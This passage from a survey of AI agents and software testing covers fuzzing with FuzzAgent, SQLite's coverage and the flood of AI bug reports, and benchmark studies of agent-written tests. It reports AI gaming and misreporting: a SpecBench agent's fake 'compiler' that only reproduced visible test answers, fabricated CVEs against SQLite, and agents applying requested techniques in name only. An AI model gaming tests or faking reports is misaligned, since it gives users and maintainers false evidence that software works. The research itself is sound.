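4. If the harness broke a rule, the agent that writes harnesses gets a correction. If the library failed on valid input, FuzzAgent reports a possible bug.

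The 20 libraries produced 1,098 crash reports, which FuzzAgent reduced to 128 possible bugs. The researchers confirmed 102 of them, and the libraries' maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90. Nearly half of the 102 were in two video libraries, libaom and libvpx. An attacker could combine two of the libaom bugs to run code remotely.

The other systems in the comparison found far fewer bugs. The table covers the 15 libraries on which all six systems ran.

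| System | Branches covered | New bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 137,900 | 76 |
| PromptFuzz | 92,909 | 5 |
| ProteusFuzz | 89,216 | 4 |
| PromeFuzz | 88,266 | 1 |
| Existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses | 81,757 | 0 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 53,159 | 0 |

The existing harnesses probably found nothing new because Google's service had already run them for a long time and developers had fixed the bugs they exposed. Reaching code that earlier fuzzing missed is therefore more useful than high total coverage. The other systems had trouble with false reports. PromeFuzz uses a language model to classify crashes without checking values in the running program, and 315 of the 316 possible bugs it reported were mistakes in its own harnesses.

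Maintainers don't always consider a genuine crash a bug. They objected to six reports that had passed the researchers' checks. In one case, libvpx ran out of memory on an enormous image, but its maintainers considered this acceptable because the video format allows images of that size. They had never written this rule down, so FuzzAgent couldn't have known it.

FuzzAgent's language model costs only about $3.17 per library. With the newer GLM-5.2 instead of DeepSeek V3.2, FuzzAgent covered 18% more branches and recognized 14 of 20 earlier false alarms as harness errors. But the 179,619 branches it covered with DeepSeek V3.2 were only 27% of the total in the 20 libraries. On the encryption library OpenSSL, the existing harnesses covered about twice as many branches as FuzzAgent did.

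The Java study's 6% gain across whole packages could partly reflect a lucky set of harnesses. When Lyu and colleagues had FuzzAgent write new harnesses for the same library, coverage typically varied by about 10%, but rerunning the fuzzing with the same harnesses changed it by about 1%.

### SQLite, with every branch covered

One of the 102 bugs FuzzAgent found is in SQLite, a small, human-written database engine used in phones, browsers and many other programs. SQLite is a good test of which bugs remain at full coverage, because its developers claim 100% branch coverage and 100% MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. The claim covers the core of the database in its default configuration and excludes extensions such as full-text search. The core library has about 156,000 lines of code, and the project has 590 times as much test code.

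SQLite's developers also go beyond the usual coverage measures. They add markers to the code for particular values that tests must try. In the shop example, a marker for `total == 50` would show that no test had used the one total that gives a wrong fee. They also run mutation tests, changing one branch instruction at a time.

Voss writes in *Six Bugs That Never Existed* that SQLite reached full MC/DC in 2009. AFL appeared five years later and still found many problems. Most were failed assertions, which are checks in the database code for conditions that should always hold. AFL also found a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. The SQLite core has 6,754 assertions. They make the database about three times slower, so the developers switch them off in the released version, but during fuzzing they turn many hidden errors into visible failures.

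SQLite's developers think full MC/DC can make code more vulnerable to fuzzing. Programmers often add checks for situations that should never arise. No test can make such a check fail, so it leaves a branch uncovered, and a programmer who wants 100% coverage has a reason to delete it. But a fuzzer or an attacker may find a way to create that situation. SQLite's developers keep these checks and exclude them when they measure coverage. They now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing, and one of their fuzzers tries about 500 million cases a day.

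### The AI bug reports of 2026

After the developers introduced that fuzzer in late 2018, reports from outside fuzzers almost stopped. But in 2026, AI agents began sending large numbers of bug reports. On May 17, SQLite's lead developer moved machine-generated reports to a separate forum (Hipp 2026, *Forum split*). SQLite's introduction to the new forum, *About This Forum*, describes an "avalanche" of AI-generated reports, many of them low-quality or about insignificant cases.

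Some of the reports were useful. Willison (2026) noted in late May that Hipp was fixing problems reported on the new forum with a flurry of code changes. SQLite refuses code written by agents but accepts their bug reports if they include a test case that reproduces the problem. In its release notes, SQLite (2026) attributes most of the fixes in its June 26 and July 24 updates to reports from AIs. The notes don't give the number of these bugs or separate those in the fully covered core from those in the extensions, so they don't show how many were in fully covered code. According to Voss, the reports had become rarer and less significant by August.

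Others were invented. In July, dozens of entries describing SQLite vulnerabilities appeared in the public CVE catalog of security flaws. Hipp (2026) wrote in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample contained no valid ones. The security company JFrog checked some of them and reported in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* that the code they cited didn't exist or was unrelated, and that the sample attacks caused no crash. Requiring a crash that someone else can reproduce is a good way to filter out such reports, because a language model can invent a bug description but can't make a test case trigger a bug that doesn't exist.

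### Which bugs survived

Some of SQLite's bugs were on lines that work for almost every input. The function `concat_ws` joins pieces of text with a separator, such as a comma. According to SQLite's list of reported vulnerabilities, a separator of more than 2 megabytes could make the calculated length of the result too large for the variable that stored it. SQLite would then reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. A test with a comma can cover the same calculation without triggering the fault.

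Other bugs depend on timing. In one of SQLite's modes, the database first writes changes to a log, and a step called a checkpoint later copies them into the main file. Once a checkpoint has copied everything, SQLite can reuse the log from the beginning. If another connection starts reusing the log just as a second checkpoint begins, that checkpoint can wrongly record the new changes as already copied. A later checkpoint then skips them, which corrupts the database.

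A SQLite developer found this bug in March 2026, but it had probably been there since 2010. According to SQLite, the developers could reproduce it only by adding code that forces the right timing. Tests could run every line involved and still miss the bug, as with the two customers buying the shop's last item. A fuzzer that only varies the input would probably miss it too.

Formal modeling is another way to search for such faults. Canonical's *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+* describes how the software company wrote a formal model of SQLite's steps so that a tool could look for an order that causes the failure. SQLite's developers estimate that the bug is no more common in practice than hardware faults, but a rare bug can still cause problems for a heavy user. Tsai (2026), in *SQLite WAL-Reset Bug*, quotes Alex Chan of the networking company Tailscale, who blames the bug for many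 of the company's outages and says it took months to track down.

Some other SQLite bugs don't show what full coverage misses, because they were in code that the coverage claim excludes. In 2026, for example, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11822* described memory errors in the full-text search extension FTS5 that a malicious database file could trigger. The memory error that Google's Big Sleep agent found in 2024, after 150 processor-hours of fuzzing had missed it, was also in an extension, although Voss presents it as a bug in fully covered code.

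### Wrong answers that don't crash

A crash-based fuzzer would also miss the bug in the shop's code. It might well try a total of 50, but `shipping_fee` would return 5 without crashing, so the fuzzer would report nothing. Sanitizers wouldn't help, since the function has no memory error. FuzzAgent and the Java system have the same limitation, so their bug counts leave out any wrong answers that the new code produced without failing.

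One remedy is to compare the program with a second implementation. Suppose someone writes another function, `fee_from_rule`, using only the shop's rule and without looking at the existing code. This test compares the two for every whole total up to 100:

```
def test_fees_agree():
    for total in range(101):
        assert shipping_fee(total) == fee_from_rule(total)
```

The test fails at 50, where one function returns 5 and the other 0. Nobody had to suspect that 50 was special or write down its expected fee. A fuzzer can make the same comparison on millions of inputs and treat any disagreement as a crash.

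SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on SQLite and on four other database systems (PostgreSQL, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and Oracle) and check that the answers agree. GraalVM's tests make a similar comparison when they have to pass both on ordinary Java and in the compiled program.

Most programs have no equivalent written by someone else to compare against. SQLite's developers also use a comparison that doesn't need one. They run most of their tests twice, once with the database's speed optimizations on and once with them off, and the answers should be identical. This can expose a faulty optimization, but not a mistake in code that both runs use.

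Independent implementations can share mistakes too. If an agent misreads the shop's rule as "more than 50" and writes both functions, the functions will agree on every total and both will be wrong at 50. A disagreement also doesn't always mean there is a bug. Two databases may return the same rows in a different order, which is allowed unless the query specifies one. Even when one answer must be wrong, somebody has to find out which.

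Researchers have also built fuzzers that look specifically for wrong answers. SQLite's developers credit Manuel Rigger's fuzzers with finding many cases in which the database returned an incorrect result. Most involved obscure conversions between data types, and a good number were in features not yet released.

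## Do more tests lead agents to better code? Two experiments

Most of the studies so far judged tests by how much code they cover or how many faults they catch, but someone who asks an agent for a repair or a new feature mainly wants a working program. Tests can help the agent find its mistakes while it can still correct them. However, they also take time to write, and a wrong expected value in a test can lead the agent to change correct code.

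### Asking agents for more tests, or fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether more tests lead agents to better code, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the issue, and has to write a patch. The issue counts as resolved if the patch passes the benchmark's own tests, which the agent doesn't see.

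The researchers compared six models from late 2025. All ran in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. Its standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to test.

| Model | Issues resolved | Issues with a new test file | Printed values per assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 3.0 |
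| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 6.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 5.0 |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 issues but resolved almost as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5 did. The figures exclude quick checks on the command line and runs of a project's existing tests, so GPT-5.2 may still have tested its patches.

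The last column comes from counting statements in the test files. The five models that regularly wrote test files used 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. In the shop example, `print(shipping_fee(50))` displays 5, which the model must recognize as wrong, while `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0` fails automatically. The agents seem to have used test files mainly to find out what the program does.

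Agents ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to resolve (6.5 times on average) than on issues they resolved (4.8 times). Hard issues probably take more attempts, so this doesn't show that testing is harmful. To get a better comparison, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to tell two models to write at least one new test file per issue and two others to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing test files | Resolved before | Resolved after | Change in input tokens |
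|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in resolved issues was statistically significant, but the changes in cost were significant for every model except Gemini, which had already written tests for most issues. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output tokens without resolving more issues overall.

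### Why a small difference doesn't make tests useless

The experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit from tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the uncertainty range for the new prompt's effect runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points (32 of 500 issues) to a gain of 1.2. Each model tried each issue only once with each prompt, and some before-and-after runs used different versions of the agent program.

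GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it resolved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had resolved. The tests may have helped with some issues and misled the model on others. But a similar number of results might have changed if the researchers had rerun the old prompt, which they didn't do.

The models that stopped writing test files could still test in other ways, so the experiment measures the value of new test files more than the value of testing. The benchmark also scores each patch only once, right after the agent writes it, so it can't measure whether the tests would catch later regressions.

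### The same agent with better and worse tests

Good and bad tests may cancel each other out in such averages. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, varied the quality of the tests on the same benchmark, while the model that repaired the code, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, stayed the same:

1. A separate test-writing agent reads the issue and the original code, but not the repair. It writes a test that fails on the original code.
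2. The repair agent writes a patch, and the system runs the test on it.
3. If the test fails, the repair agent sees the output and can revise the patch up to five times. It can't change the test.

In one example from Django, a web framework, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty. The test used an empty list and failed, so the agent corrected the condition.

The researchers also checked the tests against the official fix, which neither agent saw. In the table, a valid test is one that fails on the original code and passes on the official fix.

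| Who wrote the test | Issues with a valid test | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| The same Qwen model, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The projects' own contributors (the benchmark's official tests) | – | 69.4% |

The agent did worse with feedback from poor tests than with no feedback, probably because it changed patches to meet requirements that the issue didn't contain. Feedback from better tests helped. Some of that benefit may come from the extra rounds of work, which the agent without tests didn't get, but the agent with poor tests got those rounds too and still did worse than the agent without tests.

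Even the benchmark's own tests added only 8.2 points, so a reliable failure message often wasn't enough for this model to find the right repair. Tests that GPT-5.6 Sol generated also helped it make repairs, raising the share of issues it fixed from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its tests raised the share only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single focused test misses much of what these issues require.

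How well an agent interprets failed tests also matters. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that having agents test web applications as they built them raised accuracy with the model Sonnet from 67.8% to as much as 84.6%, but brought no consistent gain with Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 often misjudged the test results, repaired things that already worked, and used up its feedback budget before it got to the real defects.

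### Building whole programs against visible tests

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent changes an existing program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents build programs almost from scratch. Each of its 30 tasks has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent works towards the visible tests, which it can run repeatedly and which mostly check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine features in ways the specification already requires.

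In the shop, for example, a program could pass one visible test for the coupon and another for free shipping, but fail a held-out test where the coupon takes a basket of 60 below the free-shipping limit.

Zhao and colleagues measure

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

One agent's database program passed 100% of its visible tests but 35% of its held-out tests. It could join two tables and could group rows, but it couldn't group by a column that came from a join, because the code for the two features didn't share the necessary information.

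The tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The researchers used Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all the models came close to passing every visible test, but their results on the held-out tests differed widely. More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out results, but none eliminated the gap.

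The largest gaps grew with program size. At the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's size (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size predicts the gap only roughly, with an R² of 0.21.

The visible tests also got sparser as the programs got larger. The shortest tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the longest average 54 for 45,600 lines. The number of tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one, which may explain part of the trend.

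Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal it stands for. Deliberate shortcuts were rare, and most failures came from features that worked separately but not together. In the most extreme case, an agent produced a "compiler" that only reproduced the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of those and none of the held-out tests. The search program that managed the agent selected it over an earlier, genuine compiler, which had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

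Giving agents more rounds didn't reliably close the gap. One reason, which *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) also gives, is that an agent has no feedback to act on once every visible test passes.

Even with a large test suite and human supervision, an agent's code can do worse on held-out tests than on visible ones. Under continuous supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench's compiler task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The established suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it couldn't catch these failures, and line coverage can't reveal missing checks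 either.

### Adding tests that combine features

If the visible tests are too narrow, an obvious remedy is to add broader ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this by comparing three levels of visible tests, using the same held-out tests each time. At the first level, each visible test checked one feature. At the second, agents also saw tests that combine features. At the third, which they call full coverage, the added combinations were about as difficult as those in the held-out tests. "Coverage" here refers to the specified features and their combinations, not lines of code.

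The richer tests helped most with a SQL database, where the gap fell from 35 to 9 points. They exposed failures that the agent previously had no reason to look for. But with the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. The researchers think the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once because the tests set conflicting requirements for closely connected parts of the program. On several other tasks, the gap barely changed. The agents may have been unable to make those features work together, even when the tests clearly showed the problem.

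The improvement on the database task is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the task has only 11 held-out tests. Each test is worth about 9 points, so the improvement amounts to about three tests.

The gap can also shrink without the program getting better. Suppose an agent passes 100% of the visible tests and 65% of the held-out ones, for a gap of 35 points. If harder visible tests lower the first figure to 74%, the gap shrinks to 9 points even if the program is no better. Zhao and colleagues report only the gaps for this experiment, not the held-out scores.

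### When an agent's tests count as independent evidence

An agent that tests its own program may put the same mistake into both the program and the tests, or overlook something that needs testing. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that a separate agent, the verifier, should check the builder's work. They adapt three kinds of independence from standards for critical software:

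- **Technical independence:** The verifier doesn't see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. It writes its first tests from the specification, before it sees the code.
- **Managerial independence:** The builder's own process can't start, configure or stop the verifier.
- **Incentive independence:** The verifier gets no reward for a passing result.

The builder doesn't see the verifier's tests, so it can't tailor the program to them. When a test fails, the builder gets only an example of the wrong behavior and the requirement the program broke.

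Sion and April tested the first kind of independence on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Each service's specification has ten requirements. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either the same model in a new conversation or GPT-5.5. The researchers then ran all the tests on 46 versions of the services, each with a planted fault.

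| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Same model in a new conversation, from the specification | 90.6% |
| The same, with more tests after it saw the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

Starting a new conversation was enough to improve the tests. For example, a user who retries a payment should not pay twice, even after logging in again. The builder always programmed this correctly but never tested it, so its tests missed a planted fault that made the code recognize a retry only within the same login session. The verifier caught this fault or a similar one in 6 of 10 chances, while the builder's tests never caught either.

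The advantage came from a small number of faults. The full set of tests from the same model did better than the builder's on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. The verifier from another company brought no improvement, but the study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability.

The study also can't show that independent tests lead to better software. The builder's finished programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so the verifier had no real bugs to find. Even after Sion and April corrected an error in their own test software, the verifier's full test suite rejected a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. Fewer than 1% of its tests had a wrong expected value, but one such test is enough to block a release.

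### A trial that turns coverage feedback on and off

The most direct way to find out whether a coverage loop improves software is to give the same agents the same tasks with and without coverage reports, then score their programs with held-out tests. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri did this in November 2026 in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, a study mainly about keeping code simple.

After each turn in which an agent changed the code, a tool reran the agent's own tests. It then sent a list of the functions the agent had just changed, with the number of new or edited lines in each that no test had run. The target was zero such lines. The message also advised the agent to write readable code and to test edge cases and error handling. Agents in the comparison group got the same advice after each such turn but no measurements, so the comparison measures the effect of the coverage report rather than of a reminder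 to test.

Four models worked on three Python benchmarks. In Commit0, they rebuilt 25 libraries from specifications. In SlopCodeBench, they wrote 35 programs and extended each in several stages. In SWE-EVO, they updated existing projects to the next release, and the comparison includes 29 of these updates. The table shows, in percentage points, how the coverage report changed the score on the held-out tests.

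| Model | Commit0 | SlopCodeBench | SWE-EVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +1.0 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −1.6 | −0.2 | +4.5 |
| All four combined | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Uncertainty range for the combined result | −3.5 to +2.4 | −1.6 to +1.9 | −5.3 to +4.8 |

The coverage report made no detectable difference for any model on any benchmark. The reminder without measurements didn't clearly raise any model's score either, compared with no message.

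One possible explanation is that the agents ignored the reports, and on Commit0 this may be partly true. The researchers took the functions that an agent had edited while some of their lines were untested, and measured the share whose coverage later rose. On Commit0, the report made a clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna, raising that share from 59% to 86%.

On SlopCodeBench, the share rose for all four models: from 17% to 95% for DeepSeek, from 10% to 38% for GLM, from 49% to 85% for Haiku and from 26% to 84% for Luna. Without the report, these models passed between 67% and 78% of the held-out tests, so their programs had plenty of room to improve. Yet the combined result makes an average gain of more than about 2 points unlikely.

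SlopCodeBench also gives tests some chance to help later, because the agent extends its own program in three to eight stages. It starts each stage with a new conversation but keeps its tests, and the final held-out tests check that earlier features still work. If higher coverage had prevented many regressions, it should have raised the scores.

The most likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the agents chose the expected results for their new tests themselves, so the tests could repeat the agents' misreadings of the specification.

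The reports also had drawbacks. On SlopCodeBench, rerunning the tests took between a third and almost half as long as the model's own work, but on Commit0 it took less than 1% as long. With the reports, three of the four models on SlopCodeBench also put more of their code's complexity into complicated functions.

Chapados and colleagues used small, inexpensive models and a single agent program, so stronger models might make better use of the reports. The SWE-EVO estimates are also very imprecise, and those for Luna are compatible with anything from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 29.

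Coverage feedback may be more useful when agents have a reliable source of correct answers. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs in the language Lean. The original programs supply the expected outputs, so any difference in output counts as a mistake. Some agents look for inputs that reach untested code, and others repair the differences those inputs expose. This system reproduced more of the original programs' behavior than a single agent did. But the two differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much coverage guidance contributed.

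Chapados and colleagues judged the software by held-out tests. No published trial seems to have compared software built with and without a coverage loop by counting failures after release.

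## Telling an agent how to test: Dan Luu's Zstandard experiment

In the Chapados study, coverage reports showed agents which lines to test but not how to test them. Another approach is to name a testing technique and leave the agent to apply it. The programmer Dan Luu, who used to test processors for a living, tried this in 2026 with a long list of techniques. None of his instructions set up a coverage loop, so the results are only indirect evidence about coverage, but the agents' tests give clear examples of bugs that remain in covered code.

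### One task, 30 sets of instructions

In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the compression format Zstandard (Zstd) in Rust, using Codex. The task came from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, in which agents had to write a complete decoder, the program that decompresses the data, from the format's published specification. They had no internet access and never saw the tests.

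Some agents got only the task. The others also got a short instruction:

| Instruction | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Test-driven development (TDD) | Write a failing test, then the code that makes it pass |
| Rust's built-in test framework, rstest | Write ordinary tests (rstest lets them share setup code) |
| Insta | Compare the output with a saved copy |
| Property-based testing, or the libraries Proptest, QuickCheck or Hegel | Check a general rule on many generated inputs |
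| Fuzzing | Run the program on random inputs |
| Differential testing | Give several implementations the same input and compare the results |
| Metamorphic testing | Check that related inputs give outputs with the expected relationship |
| Mutation testing | Change the code slightly and see whether a test fails |
| Verus, Creusot, Kani | Check mathematically that Rust code meets a specification |
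| Lean 4, ACL2 | Write proofs that a computer can check |
| Alloy, Spin, TLA+ | Build a simplified model of the program and search it for errors |
| SMT solvers | Have a solver work out whether a set of logical conditions can hold |
| Audit | Review the finished code |
| Audit and fuzz risky areas | Review the code and fuzz the parts most likely to fail |
| Adaptive | Choose whichever techniques seem suitable |
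| "Make no mistakes" | Nothing specific (Luu included it as a joke) |

The nine tools from Verus to the SMT solvers are formal methods, which use logic to analyze a program or a model of it.

Luu tested 26 prompts, including the version with no extra instruction. Luu also tested four skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can open when needed. Codex had found three online: the official skill for Hegel, a property-testing skill from Trail of Bits, and a Rust testing skill from ECC, a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub. Luu wrote the fourth in about two minutes.

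Each of the 30 versions ran 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting called xhigh, for about 4,800 runs in total. The score was the share of runs in which the program passed every hidden test.

### No instruction was far ahead

Luu wrote down six predictions before seeing the results:

| Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|
| TDD will do poorly | 55% |
| Formal methods will not do especially well | 52% |
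| "Make no mistakes" will not beat having no extra instruction | 95% |
| The ECC skill will not do especially well | 65% |
| The Hegel skill will not do especially well | 65% |
| The Trail of Bits skill will not do especially well | 55% |

By Luu's count, all six predictions came true. Five were only that something would not stand out, and hardly anything stood out. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher than no extra instruction, but Luu found no difference in the agents' behavior and attributed the gap to chance. Luu had also privately expected Lean to do well among the formal methods and the homemade skill to do badly, and was wrong about both.

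Agents given no extra instruction did well above average, finishing ninth out of 30. TDD came 24th and Verus last. Luu's skill came first, followed by property-based testing and Proptest. The latter two were effectively the same condition, because every agent told to use property-based testing chose Proptest. At xhigh effort, fuzzing and property-based testing did slightly better on average than formal methods, but at medium effort the results were mixed.

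Luu warns against reading much into the order. Chance alone could produce the gap that a Hacker News reader saw in the chart, where the worst condition had twice the error rate of the best. If all 30 versions had the same true success rate of 80%, the standard error over 160 runs would be √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 160), or about 3.2 percentage points. The best and worst of 30 such groups typically differ by about four standard errors, or 13 points, which is enough to produce failure rates of 14% and 27%.

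The experiment also covers few tasks. Luu repeated it with IMAP, a protocol for reading email, running each version 40 times, and got similar results, including poor ones for TDD. By contrast, Willison (2026) recommends the instruction "Use red/green TDD" to get better results from coding agents. Results from two tasks with detailed technical specifications don't rule out that TDD helps with other kinds of work.

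Agents set up the experiment, which is another reason for caution. In the language comparison, Luu had over 100 setup errors fixed, counting an error once for each language it affected, and expected to find more. In the testing experiment, a few striking early results disappeared after Luu corrected a setup mistake. Luu hasn't published the code for the language comparison and left the detailed methods out of the testing article, so other researchers can't easily check either set of results.

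### Four identical streams

The agents' tests are more informative than the ranking. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, with a small "jump table" that lets the decoder find each one. The decoder has to put the results back together in the right order. Some agents tested this feature with four identical streams. This simplified example shows what such a test misses:

```
def join_streams(a, b, c, d):
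    return a + c + b + d

def test_join_streams():
    assert join_streams("xy", "xy", "xy", "xy") == "xyxyxyxy"
```

The function wrongly puts the third stream before the second, but the test passes because swapping two identical pieces changes nothing. Line coverage is 100%. The function contains no decisions, so branch coverage and MC/DC can't reveal a gap either, and a coverage loop would move on to other code. A test with the inputs "a", "b", "c" and "d" would fail, because the function would return "acbd" instead of "abcd", but its coverage report would be the same as the first test's.

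The expected value in this test is correct, unlike in many of the tests of AI-written code that Hamidi and colleagues studied. The test misses the fault because its input runs the faulty line without triggering it.

Agents also often got the direction of a stream wrong, because Zstd decoders have to read bits in the reverse of the order the encoder wrote them. Their tests missed this when the data was a palindrome, such as 1001, which is the same in both directions.

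Another common mistake was in a single calculation. The correct formula is `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, where `byte2 << 8` multiplies the second byte by 256 and `0x7F00` is 32,512. Many agents wrote `|` instead of the last plus sign. That operator combines the binary digits of two numbers without carrying, so it sometimes gives the same answer as addition:

| byte1 | byte2 | Correct result | Result with `\|` |
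|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 32,517 | 32,517 |
| 5 | 1 | 32,773 | 32,517 |

A test with the first pair of values covers the line and passes. Some agents used SMT solvers to prove facts about this calculation but then wrote it incorrectly.

In an older essay, *Given that we spend little effort on testing*, Luu quotes the testing expert Brian Marick, who argued that a weakness that coverage detects in a test suite is probably a sign of others it can't detect. If he is right, an agent that finds an untested line should also recheck the tests of the surrounding code.

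The number of tests doesn't reliably predict whether a program works either. Agents told to use Verus tested the four-stream feature in 89 of 160 runs, as often as agents with no extra instruction. But their tests were more likely to use identical streams or contain wrong expected results, and their programs did much worse on this feature. Luu couldn't explain why and thinks it may be a coincidence.

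### Techniques in name only

Luu concluded that agents mostly wrote their usual tests and applied the requested technique superficially. The table gives some examples, each from 160 runs.

| Instruction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| TDD | Wrote twice as many tests as usual, and had failing tests before writing much of the program in 67 runs |
| Rust's built-in framework | Wrote twice as many tests at medium effort and 25% more at xhigh, without more correct programs |
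| QuickCheck | Checked only one property in 63 runs |
| Differential testing | Compared something in 135 runs, but never two full implementations |
| Fuzzing | Generated random inputs with a useful structure in 10 runs, about half of which found real bugs |
| Kani | Caught one bug that was not trivial |
| Audit | Reviewed the code in 152 runs and claimed to find a problem in 151 |

With fuzzing, agents mostly sent the decoder random bytes, which it rejected as invalid, so they tested the same few error paths repeatedly. With differential testing, they tended to write the same calculation twice, including the same bug. With Verus, some of their proofs only restated their assumptions.

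TDD produced more tests of every kind, including tests of the four-stream feature. But more of these tests used easy cases, and the programs failed the hidden test for the feature more often. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which parts will be difficult. A reader on Hacker News described a similar problem with an app that needed a "Send" button. The agent tested that the button existed, but not when sending should be allowed or what should happen if it failed.

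Luu's vague instructions may have caused some of these failures. He wanted to imitate a user who has heard of a technique but has no expertise in testing. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did so. Another reader asked why Luu hadn't used an automated tool that fails the build when too many mutants survive, since an agent can't ignore a failed build as easily as an instruction. MutGen and FuzzAgent avoid this problem by running their tools automatically.

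Some models don't need detailed instructions. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes a specialized security model that set up a fuzzing campaign without being asked to.

The three skills from the web didn't help. Hegel's skill and its Rust reference add more than 20,000 tokens, and the skill raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at xhigh. Agents given the ECC skill scored almost as well as those given no extra instruction, but only because 16 of them ignored it or opened it late, and all 16 wrote correct programs. The agents that opened it early did worse than average.

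Luu's own skill was a short list aimed at common mistakes. It told agents to identify areas where subtle bugs were likely, think of plausible misreadings, and choose inputs for which the right and wrong versions would give different results. It also told them to generate random inputs that get past the first error check, and to rederive difficult results in a new conversation, though they almost never did the latter. In one run, the agent correctly identified the reversed bit order as a risk and checked it several ways, but then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so couldn't reveal a mistake.

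According to the skill text on skills.sh's *Hegel* page, property-based tests may cover few new lines and are valuable mainly for combinations and boundary cases. A filter like TestGen-LLM's could discard many of them.

### What loops do without outside feedback

Each run in the main experiment was a single attempt, but Luu also runs agents in loops that last for days. Luu reports in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that these loops "tend to degrade in productivity over time". After several days alone, they still produce something useful, but much less than when Luu checks on them daily. Agent reviews from different points of view, including deliberately contrary ones, helped but didn't replace a person.

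A small experiment in the language comparison gives one reason. Luu kept asking an agent at medium effort to continue working on its Zstd decoder, without telling it which tests had failed, until the program passed every test. On average, a single run at the much higher "ultra" setting still gave better results for the money. The agent in the loop could get stuck on a bad solution. Clearing its conversation before each round made the results worse, perhaps because the bad code was still there.

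A loop can also introduce errors into its own tests. Luu had models implement Guards of Atlantis 2, a board game with ambiguous rules, and spend a month or two checking the program for inconsistencies. They corrected some rules but broke others, and sometimes changed a correct test into a wrong one. Eventually the loop was only changing which rules were wrong. Luu then compared the program with another developer's separate version, which exposed about ten bugs in each. No agent in the Zstd experiment used this method, differential testing with two full implementations.

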